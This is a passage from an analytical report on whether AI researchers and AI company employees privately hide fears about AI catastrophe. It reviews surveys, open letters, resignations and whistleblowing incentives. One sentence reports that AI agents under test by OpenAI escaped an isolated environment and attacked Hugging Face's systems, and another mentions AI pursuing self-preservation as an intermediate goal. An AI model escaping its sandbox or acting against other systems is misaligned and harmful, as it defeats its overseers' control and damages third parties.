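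The survey included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that politicians and journalists give to extinction, and as a sign that researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology.

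The figure for existential risk depends on how the team categorised the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), general fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). AI Impacts' question grouped severe disempowerment with extinction. Adding all of these categories to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, since some answers may have fallen into several categories. That would make the combined concern larger than any single item on the list, but other concerns also grow when grouped. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of harmful, excessive or thoughtless use of AI.

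About half of the researchers in one survey gave a catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance, while about 3 per cent of those in the other named it as their main worry. These results are compatible, because a researcher can take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something else. For example, a researcher might think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and a 95 per cent chance that fake videos will distort the next election in her country. She could honestly give that 5 per cent estimate in one survey and name fake videos as her main worry in the other.

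A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction would rank that risk first if she multiplied each probability by the number of people harmed. Five per cent of eight billion is 400 million, far more people than a bad election is likely to hurt. Most people do not rank their worries this way. A man who thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of dying of heart disease in the next 20 years may truthfully say that his biggest worry is Friday's rent. The AI Impacts question that produced the 16.2 per cent mean also set no deadline, so some of the researcher's 5 per cent may refer to extinction after her lifetime.

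If the two samples had come from the same population, only about one in 15 of the people who gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance would have named it as their main worry, or about one in four on the broadest grouping. The comparison is rough because the London survey reached many scientists who only apply AI tools, as well as social scientists who study AI. The London survey took place six months before AI Impacts' fourth round.

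The London survey shows that few researchers consider existential risk their leading worry, but not that the rest dismiss it. Only 9 per cent of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but that is consistent with widespread concern, since AI Impacts found researchers who were both optimistic and worried. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the general public.

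O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and make extreme risks and promises sound more typical of the field than they are. This is nearly the reverse of the idea that researchers hide their fears. If they are right, researchers who rely on the news might overestimate how many of their colleagues put extinction first, and those with more ordinary worries might be the ones who feel alone. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask respondents what they thought their colleagues would say, so their survey tests neither possibility.

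### Concern among people who have not studied the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He also recruited safety researchers from a fellowship programme, who made up about 9 per cent of the sample.

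In Field's table of results, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The first two figures add up to 120, so at least 20 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a researcher can take a danger seriously and also think that others exaggerate it. A journalist could report either that more than three quarters of experts are concerned or that experts are divided over whether the danger is real, depending on which of the two results they used.

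Many respondents knew little about the arguments about AI risk. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as preserving themselves. According to his table, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (This conflicts with his abstract, where he reports that only 21 per cent had heard of it.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

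Field suggests that researchers would take safety more seriously if someone explained the basic concepts to them. That may be right, but the correlation between knowing these concepts and taking safety seriously could also arise because people who are already worried read about the subject. The fellowship recruits strengthen the correlation, because people whose job is AI safety will naturally know its vocabulary and care about its conclusions. The sample includes only about ten of them, so differences between the professional groups are also very uncertain.

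The finding offers another explanation for silence about catastrophic risk in laboratories. A researcher who never mentions it may not have thought about it, or may be leaving it to safety specialists. If she has not thought about it and a questionnaire asks whether researchers should be concerned, she may agree because it sounds responsible. The survey will then record a concern that she was never hiding. Ross and Wang's objection about unsettled attitudes applies with some force here, because a third of the sample barely recognised the subject.

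### Is the concern hidden?

Most machine learning researchers share some worries about AI risk but not others. The majority of AI Impacts' respondents have put the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction at 5 per cent or more, and in the latest round a bare majority put it at 10 per cent or more. Three quarters of Field's small sample thought researchers should be concerned. But only a third of NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, and few respondents in the London survey had extinction foremost in mind. Commentators who say that most AI researchers are secretly worried therefore need to specify which worry they mean.

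Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result may be more relevant than the earlier ones, because supporting a slowdown is a clearer commitment than assigning a probability, and disagreeing with one's employer or funder about it takes more courage. However, a majority in favour meets only the first of the three conditions for pluralistic ignorance.

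The 2022 evidence counts against the second condition, a shared mistake about colleagues' views, for both AGI and catastrophe. The field did appear to underestimate how many of its members thought AI could transform society. Guesswork would explain that gap only if about two thirds of respondents had been guessing, so pluralistic ignorance in the weak sense may apply there. But someone can expect a second Industrial Revolution without fearing it, and the average respondent already thought that a majority of the field, 57 per cent, expected AI could bring such a change.

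No later published survey appears to have asked researchers both how concerned they are about AI and how concerned they think their colleagues are. The closest is a standing panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which has asked members what share of the panel will choose each of several descriptions of AI progress at a future date. On average, they expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario fitted best. The institute first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, and corrected its report after critics pointed out that members had predicted their colleagues' answers, not the scenario's probability. Because the question is about how colleagues will describe future events, it cannot show whether researchers misjudge what others fear now.

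None of these surveys provides direct evidence that researchers stay silent about their views. Someone who tells AI Impacts in confidence that the risk is 10 per cent may say the same to colleagues. In its next round, AI Impacts could test whether researchers misjudge their peers' views and whether they keep their own to themselves by asking what share of the other respondents will answer 10 per cent or more, and whether respondents have ever told colleagues their own figure.

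## Private and public warnings among AI company staff

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in the introduction that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives initially signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

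Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. He said that even people in the AI community wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many would express concern in private. This is a claim of pluralistic ignorance, at least in the weak sense.

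### Testing Hendrycks's claim

An anonymous survey in 2023 that asked researchers for their own views and their estimates of colleagues' views would have mostly settled the question. Without one, the best test is the people who spoke up later. If Hendrycks was right, they should say that they had worried for years and were surprised by how many colleagues agreed. Warnings should also have spread after each publication of names, even when the technology had not changed. If he was wrong, the people who spoke up later should mostly have changed their minds recently or been saying the same thing all along.

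Surveys support Hendrycks on private concern, but not on his claim that people underestimate it. In a 2022 survey, language researchers guessed on average that 37 per cent of their colleagues thought an AI catastrophe was plausible, which was almost exactly right and far more than a handful. This is the only direct measurement, and it counts against him, though he may have meant something stronger by "doomer" and language researchers are only part of the AI community.

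"Coming out" also doesn't fit signatories who had already warned about AI in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The phrase does fit scientists who had never discussed the subject in public.

The statement may still have made it easier for others to speak, since nobody had to go first and the field respects the signatories' judgement. Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers became more willing to speak afterwards.

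### From anonymous testimony to signed letters

In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a small American company, published a report commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and it passed on some employees' concerns without naming the employees or their companies. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, one employee thought their laboratory was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their laboratory could not contain the AGI it expected to build. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said the project had become a clearing house for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe.

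This is good evidence that some staff said in confidence what they would not say in public. It does not show how many did, because TIME gives no count of worried employees and worried people had the most reason to talk to Gladstone. Harris said many of them expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. That reason to stay silent would remain even if they knew every colleague agreed with them.

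In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn". The Hill reported their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks. The dangers they listed ranged from misinformation and deeper inequality to a loss of control that might end in extinction, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

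Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" did so anonymously. Six of the seven who gave their names had left the company they were writing about, according to a list published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit organisation that supports company insiders. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. Thirteen people are too few to show what thousands of staff believe, but most of those who felt free to sign by name no longer had a job at the company to lose.

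The next letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was about 90 times as large. It launched on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from staff at the leading companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The public list had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, so the anonymous share had fallen from 46 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent.

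The letter does not prove that its 1,134 signatories had been hiding their fears, because their request was mild. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent could sign that as readily as someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Signing also carried little risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter by the next day, as the commentator thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The 2024 signatories, by contrast, were criticising their employers.

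Events may have changed opinions too. Some signatories may have become worried in July, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment earlier that month and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The number of signatures reached 1,224 on the day after publication and roughly 1,400 by September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. About four fifths of the signatures were therefore in place before the list was published. If many employees had been waiting for a thousand colleagues to sign first, publication should have prompted many more signatures. Perhaps the organisers had already reached nearly everyone who was willing to sign, or perhaps few people had been waiting.

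### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI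 Apocalypse?* listed nine people, including Coxon, who had issued warnings within 72 hours. Six of the nine still worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, compared with only one of the seven named signatories in 2024.

Zeteo's writers thought the replies read as if people had long been holding in their fears, and asked what had taken them so long. But much of what they feared was already public. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* recalls that Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety in 2024, and that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic earlier in 2026 with a warning that the world was "in peril". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been estimating the chance of extinction or something nearly as bad at between 10 and 25 per cent. Coxon's posts brought a familiar opinion to a much larger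 audience, and some colleagues put their names to it for the first time.

Coxon came closer to Hendrycks's claim. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, "but I hear the same people express fear privately", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*. If so, they were softening their public opinions, much as speakers do in the model by Ye and colleagues. But Coxon knew what they thought because they had told him. He also said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well, while OpenAI's had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his account, people at Anthropic were worried and knew their colleagues were too, while many at OpenAI were not worried enough. Neither situation is pluralistic ignorance. His account is one person's impression of two large companies, one of which he had just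 quit in protest.

### What staff polls have found

A good poll of company staff would be better evidence than any of these statements. AIWI has tried to run one, and its founder, Karl Koch, described interim results in 2025 in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About half the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it, and over 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Koch did not give the number of respondents, and AIWI had found many of them through its own network, so the percentages may describe only a few dozen people who were already interested in whistleblowing.

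AIWI has since invited employees of six companies to take another anonymous survey, designed with Coventry University. The organisers added small questions only an insider could answer, to keep out impostors without collecting names. The survey covers what concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their companies deal with reports. AIWI promised to publish a report but does not appear to have done so yet. Even a full report might not show whether staff misjudge one another's views, because AIWI's listed topics do not include how many colleagues share a concern.

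No other poll of company staff seems to exist. The survey Sandle reported in November covered AI researchers in general. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of the leading companies and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams are over-represented.

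### Contracts, shares and influence

Company staff have reasons to stay silent in public that most academics do not. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, putting at risk about $2 million in shares, or 85 per cent of his family's wealth, according to AIWI. AIWI also reports, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, that more than 500 former employees had accepted such terms. After the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements.

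A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company and a confidentiality clause protects its secrets, but neither forbids an employee from saying that AI in general might cause extinction. These contracts are therefore a good explanation of why staff did not describe what their employers were doing, which is what the 2024 signatories complained about, but a weaker explanation of why anyone kept quiet about the risk itself.

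Secrecy can also produce mistaken beliefs. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled a former OpenAI employee saying that he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. Employees who cannot discuss their work with each other may learn less about one another's worries.

Owning shares would give staff a reason to be discreet even if no contract required it. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An employee who frightens investors before the listing may lower the value of her own shares and her colleagues' shares.

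Other employees keep quiet because they want to be useful. Nanda told Palisade he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Marks said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Employees who believe that will hesitate to embarrass the company they consider the most careful.

Fear of penalties also matters. According to Koch's paraphrase, one of AIWI's respondents expected subtle and indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Alessia Vlasceanu, a researcher at the University of Manchester, interviewed AI engineers and concluded that they know and care about ethical risks but suffer professionally for raising them. Their worries covered AI ethics broadly, so the finding applies only indirectly to warnings about extinction. Internal reporting channels may not reassure staff either. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*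 points out that OpenAI's run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The law may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule, a gap that the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill in the United States, according to LawAI.

These motives should make people discreet in public but candid with colleagues, whereas pluralistic ignorance requires silence among colleagues too. The limited evidence suggests that much of the silence has been towards people outside the companies. Coxon heard fears in private, and in all six cases of named whistleblowers that AIWI has documented, the insiders first tried to raise the matter within the company. AIWI also counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously took AI safety concerns to journalists. People who go to journalists are unusual, though, and these sources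 would miss a worried employee who told nobody.

Company researchers' discretion in public could still mislead people outside the companies. A professor who knows these researchers only from their press interviews would underestimate how worried they are, and might then think her own concern is more unusual than it is.

### Does alarm serve the companies?

Critics have suspected since 2023 that company leaders' warnings are a form of advertising, since a technology that might end the world sounds powerful and so worth buying. On the day of the 2023 statement, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The writer Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight they do not intend to have. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, adds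 the charge that leaders want regulation that would favour the firms already in front. When Hubinger posted his estimate, many readers took it for a blunder or for "fear marketing" before the listing, according to Axios.

If the critics are right, executives are publicly exaggerating a fear they barely feel. That would still be preference falsification, but in the opposite direction from the one Hendrycks described.

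Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and he had given up his job to make them, so it is hard to see what he gained commercially. The marketing theory also fits the rest of the industry poorly, since many of the executives who profit most from AI have played the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which AI runs, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest survey confidentially, and so could not promote an employer by naming a high figure, also gave a median of 10 per cent. Hubinger's estimate is higher than theirs, since it covers a single decade and their question set no deadline, but not vastly higher.

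A better version of the charge concerns what companies do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies have a long history of announcing one thing while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. In the same week, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause because China would not. A company risks little by asking a government to slow it down when that government has said it won't. OpenAI answers that it is working on safeguards no government yet requires.

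Employees can be sincere even if their employer is calculating. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Executives' statements are poor evidence of private belief in either direction, and anonymous answers are better.

### Are the sceptics the quiet ones?

Hendrycks assumed that people worried about AI were holding back. Since 2023, people who doubt that AI could cause extinction may have kept quiet instead in some places.

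Researchers who doubt that AI threatens human extinction say the warnings give outsiders a false picture of the field. Baker argued that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts from harms already happening, such as exploited labour and stolen data. O'Donovan and colleagues, as the previous section described, blame a few powerful voices for the false picture. A researcher who finds extinction far-fetched now regularly reads that "AI researchers" fear it, and may conclude that she belongs to a shrinking minority. Language researchers have made this kind of mistake before, when they greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling up existing techniques.

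She might stay silent for several reasons. Noelle-Neumann expected spirals of silence on morally charged questions, and doubting a threat to everyone's life can look callous, or like a favour to industry. Disagreeing with Hinton and Bengio may look presumptuous. A false reassurance would also be remembered far longer than a false alarm.

The pressure would be greatest in a company whose leaders are worried. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority at AI companies, a junior employee who doesn't share that concern disagrees with the people who decide on her promotion. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed the July letter. Some employees may have signed because their bosses had, or because colleagues would notice if their names were missing. This is less plausible for the 267 anonymous signatories, who could get no credit for signing because nobody saw their names.

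One weakness in the case is that prominent sceptics speak publicly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the September warnings, and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has disputed such fears for years. Doubters can therefore borrow well-known arguments, which people in a spiral of silence usually lack. Another weakness is that many doubters may say little because they find the subject unimportant, just as philosophers rarely write that the external world exists. Colleagues would then overestimate how common the fear is, even though nobody had been intimidated. No survey has asked doubters whether they hold back.

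People who doubt that AI will cause human extinction may still worry about its other harms. According to AIWI, Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after executives blocked her research on the risks of AI. Her work concerned harms such as discrimination. In a large company, criticizing a product already on sale may be riskier for an employee than warning about a hypothetical one.

### Universities, companies and safety organisations

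Who is keeping quiet probably depends on where people work. In universities, people worried about AI have had more reason for caution. When Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers, most of whom were academics, a majority found an AI catastrophe implausible, as respondents had predicted. An academic who feared one risked looking unserious, though less so after Hinton and Bengio signed the statement.

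At launch, the July letter had 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, although Google and Meta employ far more people than the other two. The organisers may have had more friends at Anthropic, but the figures suggest that the same opinion could be common at one company and unusual at another. A worried researcher at Meta, whose chief executive has dismissed such fears, may resemble the person Hendrycks had in mind, while an unworried researcher at Anthropic may be in the opposite position. Opinions also differ between teams, since people who choose to work on safety are more likely to be worried than people who build products.

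Organisations devoted to AI safety recruit people who already accept the danger. For example, the interviewer in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, acknowledged that everyone he asked was at least somewhat convinced that AI poses an existential risk. Suppose 14 members of a 20-person safety team think catastrophe is a serious possibility and six doubt it. If 12 of the 14 voice their view but only one of the six does, a newcomer hears worry from 12 of the 13 who speak, or 92 per cent, although only 70 per cent of the team is worried.

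Pooling these settings could hide errors in each. If academics underestimated their colleagues' concern by 15 points and an equal number of safety staff overestimated theirs by 15, the average perception gap would be zero, and everyone would appear to have judged their colleagues correctly. To avoid this, respondents would have to estimate opinion in their own workplace as well as in the whole field, and the organisers would have to publish results for each setting separately.
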